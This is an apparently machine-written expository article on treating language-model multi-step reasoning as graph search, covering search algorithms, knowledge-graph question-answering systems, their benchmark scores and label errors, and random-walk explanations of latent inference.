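# Multi-step reasoning in language models as search and computation on graphs

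## Graphs, search and language models

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate conclusions. For example, naming the currency of the country whose capital is Paris requires combining two facts: Paris is the capital of France, and France uses the euro. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to combine facts or calculations in this way. Researchers have found it useful to describe this reasoning as movement through a graph, a set of points connected by links. The points represent facts, entities or states of a problem, and each link represents a single inference. Solving the problem means finding a route from the starting facts to the answer.

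Graphs appeal to researchers because they are well understood. Computer scientists have had procedures for searching them since the 1950s and know how long those procedures take. Researchers can also generate as many new graph problems as they like, at any difficulty. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning inside language models, claims that most complex reasoning and planning tasks reduce to graphs of entities and relations. That may be true, but the reduction fits some tasks much better than others.

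### Nodes, edges and hops

Formally, a graph is a pair of sets: a set of nodes, and a set of edges, each of which is a pair of nodes. In a directed graph the pairs have an order, so an edge 5→3 runs from 5 to 3 and offers no way back. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, use a small directed graph as their worked example. It has six nodes and five edges:

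2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4, 5→3

A path is a sequence of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next, such as 5→3→6. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node, and this graph has none. Node B is reachable from node A if a path leads from A to B. Nodes 1, 3, 4 and 6 are reachable from node 5, but node 2 is not, because no edge points into it. Much of the literature uses "graph connectivity" for the question of whether one node is reachable from another.

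A knowledge graph adds labels to the edges and stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which specifies the web's standard format for such data, defines a graph as a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Each step along an edge is a hop. The currency question takes two hops, from Paris to France and from France to the euro. France, which the question never names, is the bridge entity. Rameshkumar and colleagues give a question about the asteroids discovered between two others that would take 177 hops through Wikidata5M, a large public knowledge graph.

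Triples are limited because each one relates exactly two things. "Anna sold Ben the house" involves three, and the usual workaround is to create a node for the sale and link Anna, Ben and the house to it. This adds hops that don't correspond to any step of reasoning.

### Searching by hand

To get from node 5 to node 6, breadth-first search explores all nodes one step from node 5, then all nodes two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then backs up and tries another. *Basic Graph Algorithms* (Erickson, 2017) presents both as one procedure that keeps a list of nodes waiting to be explored. The procedure takes a node from the list, marks it, adds the nodes its edges lead to, and repeats. The search is breadth-first if the oldest entry leaves the list first (a queue) and depth-first if the newest does (a stack).

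Here are both searches on the five-edge graph. The next entry is the leftmost one in the queue and the rightmost one in the stack. The depth-first search happens to try node 4 before node 3.

| Step | Breadth-first takes | Queue afterwards | Depth-first takes | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4, 3 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 1 | 4 | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
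| 5 | 6 | empty | 6 | empty |

Both searches reach node 6. If each search records which node led to each new one (3 led to 6, and 5 led to 3), reading the record backwards gives the path 5→3→6. The depth-first search wasted two steps on the dead end 4→1, and would have gone straight to the goal had it chosen 3 first. Breadth-first search can't reach the goal early through a lucky choice like this, but it always finds a path with the fewest possible edges. Course notes from the University of Washington show that both searches do a constant amount of work per node and per edge, so their running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

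The distance from start to goal is a poor measure of how hard a search problem is. In a single chain of a thousand nodes, the right first step is obvious because there is only one. Researchers therefore use lookahead, the number of steps one must search from the start before the correct first step is certain. From node 5, the first step can go to 4 or 3. Searching one step doesn't show which is correct. Searching two steps reaches the goal through 3 and node 1 through 4, so the lookahead is 2. The number of branches, meaning the edges that leave the start node, is also 2, so a random guess is right half the time.

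Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give a formula. Let $P$ be the path to the goal and let the $S_i$ be the other paths that leave the start without touching $P$ again. Then

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

where the bars count edges. On the example both lengths are 2. Now add the edges 6→7, 7→8 and 8→9 and make 9 the goal. The distance rises to five, but the lookahead stays at 2, because the wrong branch still runs out after two steps and only node 3 is left. (Rameshkumar and colleagues compute lookahead with a modified breadth-first search, which would return 3 here: it counts the extra round in which node 1 turns out to lead nowhere. At the lookaheads of several hundred on which they test current models, the difference hardly matters.) Saparov and colleagues use the same measure to control what small models see in training.

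### Paths as proofs

The five-edge graph can also be read as a logic problem, in which node 5 means "Alice is a mammal", 3 means "Alice is warm-blooded", 6 means "Alice can shiver", 4 means "Alice has fur", 1 means "Alice sheds" and 2 means "Alice is a bird". Each edge becomes a rule of the form "if A then B", such as "if Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded" or "if Alice has fur, she sheds". The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. The proof goes through "Alice is warm-blooded", just as the path goes through node 3. "Alice has fur" is also true but doesn't help the proof, and it corresponds to the dead end through node 4.

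Saparov and colleagues use these sentences as their own illustration. Each path-finding problem of this kind corresponds to exactly one proof problem in a small fragment of logic, and vice versa. Since almost any richer logic contains that fragment, they argue that a model that cannot find paths has no chance at harder proofs. The converse does not follow, because a model that finds paths has shown only that it can handle the fragment.

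Most importantly, the fragment lacks rules with several premises. Two edges lead into "warm-blooded", one from "mammal" and one from "bird", and either is enough. Most steps in mathematics and arithmetic need several earlier results together. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the two before it, so computing the fifth requires both the third and the fourth. Erickson calls the diagram of such a calculation a dependency graph; the machine-learning literature usually calls it a computation graph. It looks like a graph for path finding, but solving it requires computing every node the answer depends on, each after its inputs. There are no wrong branches to avoid, but an error at any of these nodes can make the answer wrong.

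Many tasks also come without a list of their states. In the graph of a Rubik's Cube, the nodes are positions and the edges are single turns, but people don't write out the graph before they start solving. Erickson points out that search still works if one can generate the possible moves from any given position. Real proofs are harder because a node can have infinitely many edges leaving it. For example, from x = y one may conclude xz = yz for every z. For published mathematical proofs, Rameshkumar and colleagues count the lines of the proof as a rough substitute for calculating lookahead.

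### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In use, next-token prediction is a loop in which a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training uses a different loop, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on distinguishing the two. Under the standard training method, teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a known answer given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "5, 3, 6", the model learns to produce the 6 after being given the correct 3, even if it would have written 4 on its own. In use, a model that writes 4 has to continue from that 4.

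Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates these lists in a fixed number of rounds, called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from others, with weights that depend on the content. One layer might combine the edges 5→3 and 3→6, so that later layers can use the fact that 6 is reachable from 5. The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive rounds of computation the network can do before it produces a token.

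Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each written token becomes input for another full pass through the layers. In latent reasoning, the model writes no intermediate steps, so it must combine the facts inside the network. *The Depth Ceiling* isolates latent reasoning by training models on final answers alone and asking only for the first node of the correct branch. In practice, chain of thought also involves latent reasoning. A model that writes "5, 3, 6" step by step still has to choose 3 over 4 at the start, and unless it first writes out its exploration of the branches, it must look two steps ahead within a single pass.

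### Where the graph is

Calling a task a graph problem doesn't specify where the graph is stored, which affects how to interpret a failure. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) defines an underlying graph whose nodes are reasoning states and whose edges are valid transitions, and distinguishes reasoning supported by an explicit subgraph from reasoning without that support. A slightly finer distinction is useful.

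The graph may sit in an external store, such as a knowledge graph in a database. A program fetches the edges at each node and the model chooses among them, so a fact missing from the store can be distinguished from a wrong choice by the model. The graph may instead be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up an edge there directly, so the only way to check for it is to ask the model. If the model gets the two-hop question about Paris wrong, it may lack one of the facts, or it may be able to state each fact when asked but fail to combine them.

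An in-context graph is one that the prompt spells out, as when a user types in the five edges above. Because the prompt contains every edge, mistakes cannot be due to missing information, so experimenters who want to study search by itself tend to use this kind of graph. Finally, the graph may be only the dependency structure of a task. A request to multiply two four-digit numbers, for example, doesn't mention nodes or edges. The researcher draws the computation graph, usually after the fact, and whether anything inside the model corresponds to it is an open question in each case.

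### What it means to say that a model runs a graph algorithm

If a model correctly answers the question about nodes 5 and 6, and thousands like it, people will say it performs graph search, but they may mean any of several different things.

They may mean that a network of this design could do so with some setting of its weights, a claim best supported by a proof or an explicit construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a simplified transformer. A graph can be written as a table with a 1 wherever an edge exists. Multiplying the table by itself makes the entry for nodes 5 and 6 nonzero, because a two-step path joins them, and further multiplication picks up longer paths. The paper shows that each extra layer can triple the length of path this method detects. Two layers cover graphs in which the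 greatest distance between connected nodes is 9, and three layers cover 27.

Existence proofs of this kind don't show whether training ever finds the weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that reproduces it, which is true but uninformative about the models people actually train. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) separates whether suitable weights exist from whether training finds them for the same reason. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes how researchers can compile an algorithm directly into a network's weights, while ordinary training on the same problem fails to find that solution, even for fairly simple problems.

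Others mean only that the output looks like search, as when a model writes that it is trying one branch, giving up and going back. Such text is weak evidence about the process that produced it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested models trained on written traces of A\*, a search algorithm that always expands the option with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. On 30-by-30 mazes, these models often gave a correct route after a trace that broke the rules of A\*. If the models relied on a valid trace to find the route, an invalid trace should usually have led to a wrong route. *ChainSearch* (2026) is more careful than most papers about this distinction. It uses A\* to write training examples for an arithmetic puzzle, but states that readers should not assume the trained model carries out A\* internally.

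The most interesting claim, that the model learned the algorithm, is also the hardest to support, because a shortcut can achieve high accuracy on familiar problems. Ye and colleagues found that their models learned the matrix method when most training graphs were small enough for the number of layers, but learned to guess from the number of edges at each node when too many graphs were larger. Testing on graphs unlike the training set can expose such a shortcut, but stronger evidence requires intervening inside the network. Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes weakened the model's answer, and checked whether the weights that mattered together formed a search procedure. They ran the same analysis on an untrained network to make sure that their method did not find algorithms where none had been learned. They allow that other heuristics may operate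 alongside the one they identified.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the evidence similarly, with behaviour at the bottom, the information encoded in the network's internal activity in the middle, and whether the network causally uses that information at the top. For bare language models, evidence at the upper levels comes mostly from narrow domains such as board games. For models that act as agents, there is almost no evidence from inside the network, so the claim that such a system "searches" a graph is, for now, nearly always about its behaviour.

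## Language models that follow paths through a knowledge graph

Multi-step reasoning is easiest to inspect when the graph is stored outside the model, because every step through the graph leaves a record. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system must follow edges in a knowledge graph from the entities in the question to the answer. Most researchers test this on Freebase, a general-knowledge graph with about 88 million entities and 126 million triples, frozen since 2016.

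Most research in this field uses two question sets. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) contains questions collected from Google's search suggestions and answered by paid annotators. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) is a harder set derived from WebQSP. A program added conditions to the formal database queries behind the WebQSP questions, and crowdworkers reworded the results (*KG-Guard*, 2026). Although both sets are used to test "multi-hop reasoning", most of their test questions take only one or two hops. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that 1,033 of the 1,639 WebQSP test questions take a single hop, and only 560 of the 3,520 in CWQ take three or more.

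### One question, two early designs

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?" Answering it takes two hops, from Northern District to Israel and from Israel to its parliamentary system. Without a graph, ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country was meant. The paper's system answers the question in three stages.

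First, the model reads the question and writes a plan. The plan is a relation path, meaning a sequence of edge labels without any entities: "first-level division of", then "form of government". The system keeps the three most probable plans. Next, an ordinary program starts at Northern District and runs a breadth-first search that follows only the labels in each plan. It finds Israel and then "parliamentary system". Finally, the model receives the retrieved paths as text and writes the answer. In symbols, for a question $q$, a graph $G$, an answer $a$ and a relation path $z$,

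$$P(a \mid q, G) = \sum_z P(a \mid q, z, G)\, P(z \mid q)$$

where the last factor is the planning stage and the one before it covers retrieval and answering. The planning factor doesn't contain $G$, because the model plans without looking at the graph. It therefore has to learn Freebase's labels beforehand. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the shortest paths between the entity in each training question and the known answer. This is a convenient source of examples but not a clean one. If someone was born and died in the same city, "place of death" is as short a path to their birthplace as "place of birth".

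*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows the model the available edges before it chooses. For the same question, a program would list every relation attached to Northern District, and the model would keep at most three, perhaps "first-level division of", "contains" and "time zone". The program would then fetch the entities at the other ends, and the model would again keep at most three partial paths, one ending at Israel. Next, the model would judge whether these paths are enough to answer the question. They don't yet include a form of government, so a second round would start from the entities the model kept, find the right relation at Israel and reach the answer.

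This procedure, called beam search, is a breadth-first search that keeps only $N$ partial paths in each round. For a maximum depth $D$, it needs up to $2ND + D + 1$ calls to the model, or 22 at the paper's setting of $N = D = 3$. Reasoning on Graphs only plans once and answers once, but Think-on-Graph requires no training and works with any model that can follow the instructions.

A plan written in advance may contain a relation that Freebase doesn't have, in which case the retrieval returns nothing. Think-on-Graph only follows relations that exist in the graph, but it can discard the right one, and it can't return to a branch it has discarded.

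If the search reaches its maximum depth without enough evidence, the model answers from memory alone. It can also use memory to fill a gap during the search. One of the paper's examples asks for the majority party of the country whose capital is Canberra, but the graph has no edge for the majority party. The model finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and recalls Albanese's party from memory, which gives the right answer.

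### Training the model to explore

Well before researchers used language models to follow paths through knowledge graphs, they trained other programs to do it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (2018), an agent picks one outgoing edge at a time and gets a reward of 1 for stopping at a correct entity and 0 otherwise. This reward has two known faults. The agent gets 0 for a true answer that the graph doesn't record, and it gets 1 for reaching a correct entity by an irrelevant path.

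Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, tackle the second fault by rewarding the route as well. They first fine-tune a small model on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Then they have it attempt each question several times and adjust its weights so that the attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward is

$$R = F_1 + \alpha \cdot \frac{\text{reference triples mentioned}}{\text{all reference triples}}$$

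where $F_1$ combines precision (how many of the given answers are right) with recall (how many of the right answers were given), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the path. To obtain reference paths where a question set has none, they run a breadth-first search between question and answer and have a language model remove the irrelevant routes. A triple counts as mentioned if the names of its subject, relation and object all occur somewhere in the model's reasoning. That is a loose test, since the three names could come from three unrelated sentences.

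The path reward improves accuracy modestly. Without it, the score of the trained Llama 3.1 8B falls from 82.6% to 81.5% on CWQ and from 92.8% to 90.2% on WebQSP. The reward changes the reasoning more. On CWQ, it makes the output about a quarter shorter, and the share of reference triples that the model finds rises from 69% to 72%.

Explore-on-Graph explores only an excerpt of the graph, which a separate program selects and places in the prompt, so the model cannot find an edge that the excerpt lacks. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already trained a model to query a graph server and read the results before its next step. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, do the same with a single search tool. The model gives the tool a list of entities and a direction, and the tool returns all the adjacent triples from a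 live copy of Freebase.

Their training begins with demonstrations by a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. For each training question, this teacher sees the formal query that yields the answer and walks the corresponding path with the search tool. The small model imitates these walks and then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = g \cdot r_{\text{em}} \cdot \max\bigl(0.3,\ 1 - 0.05\,\max(0,\ n - T)\bigr)$$

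Here $g$ is 1 if the model used the tool at least once and formatted its answer properly, $r_{\text{em}}$ is 1 if the set of answers is exactly right, $n$ is the number of searches, and $T$ is the number allowed before the penalty begins. Because the factors are multiplied, a short search that gives a wrong answer never scores higher than a long search that gives a correct one.

Search-on-Graph-R1 gained most of its skill from the demonstrations. Imitation alone brought Llama 3.1 8B to about 86% on CWQ, and reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 points. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached only 63%. With 2,700 training questions instead of 8,700, the gain from reinforcement learning grew to almost 8 points, so it partly makes up for scarce demonstrations. Yan and colleagues instead credit reinforcement learning with most of Explore-on-Graph's ability. The teachers may explain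 the difference. Explore-on-Graph's teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find the path in the excerpt itself, and it scores only 65.5% on CWQ when given the same input, whereas Search-on-Graph-R1's teacher was given the path.

### Scores with and without the graph

The table gives Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer is correct, although some papers count a question as correct if any right answer appears in the output. Each system's figures come from its own paper. Explore-on-Graph does not test its model without a graph, so the baseline in its row comes from Search-on-Graph-R1, which uses the same model.

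| System | Model | WebQSP without graph | WebQSP with graph | CWQ without graph | CWQ with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, answering model not fine-tuned | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 64.4 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 56.4 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, fully trained | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 64.4 | 85.7 | 34.6 | 62.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, better variant | Llama-2-Chat 70B | 57.4 | 68.9 | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, better variant | ChatGPT | 62.2 | 76.2 | 38.8 | 58.9 |
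| Think-on-Graph, better variant | GPT-4 | 67.3 | 82.6 | 46.0 | 69.5 |
| Explore-on-Graph | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 82.6 or 86.6 |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 91.7 | 42.0 | 88.7 |

(The Explore-on-Graph paper reports both figures for CWQ. Think-on-Graph has a cheaper variant that keeps entities at random instead of asking the model.)

The gains range from 10 to 47 points, but in the trained systems they combine the effect of the graph with the effect of training. The model with the graph was trained on thousands of these questions, while the model without it was trained on none. Search-on-Graph-R1 separates the two effects by also testing the untrained Llama 3.1 8B with the search tool and instructions. That model scored about 50% on WebQSP and between 32% and 35% on CWQ, both lower than its scores from memory. On these two question sets, access to the graph made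 the small model worse until it was trained to navigate the graph. On a third set, GrailQA, the tool helped even the untrained model, which scored about 55% with it and at most 29% from memory.

The Think-on-Graph rows show that larger models benefit from the graph on WebQSP and CWQ without any training. Much of the benefit comes from the choice of edges. When Sun and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's pruning with BM25, a standard measure of word overlap, the score on a sample of 1,000 WebQSP questions dropped from 76.2% to 58.7%, below the 62.0% that ChatGPT scored on the same sample without a graph.

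The size of the gain also depends on the measure. In *RouterKGQA*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) re-ran several systems on one copy of Freebase. With GPT-4o-mini, Think-on-Graph raised Hits@1 on WebQSP from 64.9% to 77.2%, but F1 only from 48.6% to 50.0%. Many questions have several correct answers, and a search that keeps three branches can easily find one of them and miss the rest.

### Answers from the graph and answers from memory

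A model that scores 62% on WebQSP without a graph can often answer from memory before searching one. Liu and colleagues therefore propose the Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR), which measures how much a model's answers rely on the graph. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from operations on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates but the model chooses among them from memory, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. KGR is the average score over all questions, and multiplying it by F1 gives Faithful-F1.

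With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, Think-on-Graph reached an F1 of 41.2% on CWQ, only 6 points above chain of thought without a graph. Its KGR was 30.3%, so its Faithful-F1, the product of the two, was 12.5%. On WebQSP, its F1 was 57.5%, its KGR 56.5% and its Faithful-F1 32.5%. Liu and colleagues' own system, which searches over relations and never prunes individual entities, reached an F1 of 57.8% and a KGR of 69.1% on CWQ.

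These measures are useful, but cruder than they look. A KGR of 30.3% could mean that 39% of the answers came from memory alone and the rest were half-grounded, or that 70% came from memory alone and the rest were fully grounded. KGR doesn't measure whether the path was the right one, so an answer at the end of an irrelevant path still counts as 1. Faithful-F1 multiplies two averages over the whole question set, so it doesn't show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. A system with an F1 and a KGR of 50% each scores 25%, whether all of its correct answers came from the graph or none did.

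Scoring the path itself is more informative. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, remove nearly everything from the system except the choice of edges. At each node, a program lists the outgoing edges, and the model replies with the number of one edge and whether to stop. The entity where it stops is the answer, so the model cannot answer from memory at the end. The researchers score each path by its path edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's sequence of edges into the reference sequence.

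They tested eight models of at most 8 billion parameters, each with one worked example in the prompt. On a small graph of family relations, Ministral 3 8B gave more correct answers than Gemma 4 E4B (94% against 91%), but Gemma's paths were closer to the reference paths (an average distance of 0.16 against 0.21). With only 101 questions, these gaps are too small to rank the two models. The differences were much larger on a graph of 38,516 entities. Ministral answered 89% of the questions correctly at an average distance of 0.36, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model that both 2026 systems train, answered 35% correctly at a distance of 2.23.

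The study also tested a program that is given the correct answer and takes a shortest path to it. The program's paths were an average distance of 1.67 from the reference paths, which averaged 2.5 edges. A shortest path to the right answer is therefore often not the path that the question describes. This casts doubt on the shortest-path examples used to train Reasoning on Graphs, though the problem may be larger or smaller in Freebase.

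Hernandez and colleagues then put the three strongest models into a Think-on-Graph-style search with three retained paths. Qwen3 8B's best-ranked path ended at a right answer in 39% of cases, but the model's written answer was correct in 69%. Some of that difference may come from evidence on the other two paths, and the rest must come from memory or guesswork. Without the beam search, the same model had reached the right entity 82% of the time with a fifth of the calls. The search changed the prompts, the pruning and the stopping rule together, so the result doesn't show that beam search itself is harmful.

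### Wrong labels

All of these scores are reliable only if the answers in the question sets are right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets by hand. They judged only 52% of their WebQSP sample and 49% of their CWQ sample to be correct. The WebQSP sample had 100 questions, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way, but even 62% would be bad.

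Some of the recorded answers are wrong, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are out of date. One lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the president of Peru. Some questions have no definite answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with kids today. Exact matching adds further errors. For example, it marks "Australian dollar" as wrong because the currency's recorded name is "AUD".

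Most of the errors appear to lie in the match between questions and their recorded answers, with far fewer in the triples themselves. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) estimated that 1.7% of the facts it retrieved for WebQSP and CWQ questions were wrong, or 4.2% when GPT-5 did the labelling. Both estimates rely on language models' judgements.

These flaws favor systems that read the graph. A model that answers from memory loses a point for naming Peru's current president, because the annotators used an old copy of Freebase. A system that reads the same copy gives the expected answer. Comparisons with and without the graph therefore probably exaggerate how much the graph helps. Training can add a further advantage, because a model that has seen thousands of these labels can learn their patterns. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions and graph excerpts as their trained 8-billion-parameter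 model, and GPT-5 scored 74.1% on CWQ, well below the smaller model. The smaller model's familiarity with the labels is a more likely explanation for the gap than better reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also built a cleaner set of 10,787 questions from Wikidata and found 96% of a sample correct. GPT-4o answered 54.2% of these questions correctly from memory and 59.9% with Think-on-Graph, a much smaller gain than on the older sets. It reached 84.9% when the researchers gave it the few triples behind each question. That condition makes the task easier, because so few triples leave few candidate answers. Still, the 25-point gap between this result and Think-on-Graph's suggests that these systems lose more accuracy in finding the right part of the graph than in reading it.

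Reference paths can also be wrong, which affects any score based on them. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) examined PathQuestion, whose questions are generated by filling templates from paths. One question treats Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. as somebody's daughter. A model that took such a question literally would leave the reference path and lose points. The paper doesn't estimate how common these cases are. As a sensible precaution, *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) had two people check whether each sampled question asks for the same steps as its formal query.

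### Errors on the path and errors elsewhere

Describing these tasks as path finding explains three kinds of failure well, one of which is a missing or outdated edge, as in the Canberra example. Because the path is explicit, a person can find and fix the fault. When Think-on-Graph gave an outdated name for a baseball team's training stadium, the path showed which triple was out of date.

A model can also choose a wrong relation. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to write relation paths and found that it predicted the correct number of hops for 97% of CWQ questions. Its hop count stayed reliable even when the relations were wrong, so the model evidently learned the structure of questions better than Freebase's names for relations. Their system runs each path to check it and calls a larger model to repair any path that returns nothing. This catches relations that don't exist at the current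 node, but misses a wrong relation if the path still returns a result.

A beam search can also lose answers when there are many branches. Liu and colleagues point out that a search for American directors who have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor has to pass through 97 winners. A beam of width three drops 94 of them, along with every director who worked only with those. Some Freebase entities also have no readable name, only a code such as m.0f4vbz, so the model has nothing to base its choice on. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing among entities by following "winner" and then "worked with" for all of them at once, much as Reasoning on Graphs does. Excess depth still hurts their search. Four hops already covered every question, and raising the limit to five lowered the CWQ score from 67.0% to 64.7%.

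The path description is less useful at the start of the search, when the system has to match words in the question to nodes. "George Wilson" in one WebQSP question could be a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip neighbour or one of several athletes. Reasoning on Graphs and Search-on-Graph-R1 skip this step because the question sets supply the correct starting entities. According to the Search-on-Graph-R1 paper, scores would probably be lower without them. The paper also excludes GrailQA questions that mention no particular entity, since the search would have no starting node.

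Conditions on the answer are a larger gap, because about two thirds of the CWQ questions include one. Checking some conditions requires a second path. To find which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington", Liu and colleagues' system follows one path from Robinson to eight teams and another from those teams to their songs, then keeps the team with that song. Think-on-Graph made 32 model calls on this question and answered "University of Washington", which is the right institution but not the recorded team. Removing the second path from Liu and colleagues' system lowered its CWQ score from 67.0% to 60.3%.

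Questions involving comparisons, dates or superlatives are harder to answer by following paths. No edge leads to "the largest" of a set, so a program has to collect all the candidates and compare their values. In Yan and colleagues' breakdown of CWQ, an older system, GCR, fell from 79% on one-hop questions to 48% on those with four or more hops, as one would expect if length were the main difficulty. Explore-on-Graph fell less, scoring 84% on one hop, 79% on two, 83% on three and 77% on four or more. Its lowest score in the breakdown, 73%, was on superlatives.

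## Language models trained on random walks through a knowledge graph

A program can often infer a missing fact in a knowledge graph from the edges around it. If the graph records that the American footballer Hines Ward plays for the Steelers and that the Steelers play in the NFL, the program can infer that Ward plays in the NFL. *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models draw new conclusions in a similar way, connecting two concepts by adding up the many indirect paths between them that appeared in training. Here the graph is in the model's weights, and the model gives the end of a path without writing out the steps.

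### The path ranking algorithm

The hypothesis uses the mathematics of the path ranking algorithm. *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (Lao, Mitchell and Cohen, 2011) applied this method to NELL, a program that had extracted about half a million facts from web pages. Strict logical rules were too brittle for this data because some facts were wrong and many were missing.

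In the path ranking algorithm, a rule is a sequence of edge labels, like the relation paths in Reasoning on Graphs. A random walker starts at the entity in question and follows the labels, choosing at random wherever several edges have the right one. Under the rule "plays for team, then team plays in league", a walker from Hines Ward always ends at the NFL. A walker from Eli Manning reaches "Giants", a name shared by a football team and a baseball team, and ends at the NFL only half the time. The score of an entity $e$ for a starting entity $s$ is

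$$\text{score}(e; s) = \sum_P \theta_P\, h_{s,P}(e)$$

where $h_{s,P}(e)$ is the probability that a walk from $s$ along the rule $P$ ends at $e$, and $\theta_P$ is the weight of the rule. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, sets the weights from facts that are already in the graph.

A rule can be useful even if it isn't a good inference. "Go to any professional athlete, then to that athlete's league" scores each league by its share of all athletes, which is a reasonable guess when there is no better evidence. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes a more specific learned rule, that a person probably attended a college if the team that drafted them belongs to it. Few possible rules are useful. For an average relation in NELL, only 63 of the 15,376 candidates of up to three edges survived filtering and training.

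Human judges checked samples of the predictions for eight relations. They found 62% of the algorithm's top 1,000 predictions correct, against 7% for NELL's logical rules. Much of that gap arose because the logical rules often produced only a few dozen predictions, and Lao and colleagues counted the missing ones as errors. Among the top ten predictions, the two methods were about equally accurate (79% and 76%).

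### Adding up paths in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues use nearly the same score. For a starting entity $e_1$, a relation $r$ and a possible answer $e_2$,

$$S_w(e_2 \mid e_1, r) = \sum_h w_r(h)\, P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$$

where $h$ is a rule, $w_r(h)$ is its weight for the relation $r$, and $P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)$ is the probability that a walk following the rule reaches the answer.

Suppose a graph doesn't record where Portugal is, and Portugal's only edge goes to its neighbour Spain. Spain has three edges, two to its neighbours Portugal and France and a "located in" edge to Europe. Under the rule "neighbour of, then located in", the walker moves to Spain with probability 1 and then to Europe with probability 1/3, so the rule has probability 1/3. (Lao and colleagues' walker would consider only the "located in" edges at Spain, which would make the probability 1. Wang and colleagues count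 all the edges because the walks in their training data can follow any of them.) If France also has three edges, one of them to Europe, the longer rule "neighbour of, neighbour of, located in" reaches Europe with probability 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If both rules have weight 1, Europe's score is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9.

Wang and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a constant $T$, taking the exponential, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. They set $T$ to 0.01, so an answer that scores only 0.1 higher than another becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

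They then trained GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters, from scratch on each of five knowledge graphs. The training text consisted of random walks written as triples, such as "Portugal neighbour-of Spain. Spain located-in Europe." Every entity and relation had its own new token, so the model couldn't draw on the meanings of names. In the test, the model received the first two parts of a triple missing from the training graph, such as "Portugal located-in", and had to predict the third.

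On the two smallest graphs, the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the path sum, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}[P, Q] = \sum_e P(e) \log \frac{P(e)}{Q(e)}$$

This measure is zero when the path sum $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ are identical, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to answers that $P$ favours. The researchers computed one path sum with learned weights and another with every rule weighted 1.

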